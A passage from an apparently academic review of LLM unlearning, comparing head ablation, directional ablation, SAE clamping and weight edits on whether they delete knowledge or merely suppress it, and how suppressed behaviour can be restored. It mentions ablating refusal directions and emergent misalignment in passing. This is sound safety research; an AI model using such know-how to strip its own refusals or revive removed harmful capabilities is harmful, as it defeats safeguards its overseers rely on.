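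Other work finds that unlearning often changes mainly the output. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), unlearning left activations nearly unchanged through the first two-thirds of the layers, and they diverged only afterward. This is weaker evidence than a causal test, because Lee and colleagues found that CKA, a measure of how similar two models' representations are, poorly distinguished models that had learned the facts from those that had not. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that suppression-based methods leave the target's representations largely intact, and proposes making those representations resemble the ones for unknown names.

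### Does any grain come closer to deletion?

*SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, classifies interventions on a model's activations as suppression. This label fits every run-time method, whether it ablates a head, a direction or an SAE feature, because the weights that produce the behavior remain in the model. But run-time methods can differ in how many routes to the behavior they block.

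Ablating a larger component doesn't guarantee more complete removal. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers, and later layers still restored most of the lost logit. Directional ablation at every layer covers all components at once, but only along the chosen direction, and some refusals remained. SAE clamping can also be incomplete. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressed behavior could often be restored while the clamped features stayed fixed, mostly through the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

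There is somewhat better evidence that fine-grained weight edits delete knowledge, since models regained less of it after PISCES and some embedding edits than after fine-tuning methods such as RMU. But EU-K, the only method that resisted restoration completely, is among the coarsest because it resets entire layers. These results come from different tasks and tests, so they don't show that either fine or coarse edits are inherently closer to deletion.

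The share of the behavior's representation that an edit covers seems to matter more. Penalizing a second set of features kept emergent misalignment lower, and adding embedding edits to RMU reduced what Llama could relearn. However, wider coverage usually makes an edit somewhat less selective.

A direct comparison would tune head ablation, directional ablation and SAE clamping to suppress the behavior equally well, then apply the same restoration test to all three. Lee and colleagues' depth score could be that test, since it needs only the edited model's activations and two reference models, but so far they have used it only on models trained further to unlearn something.
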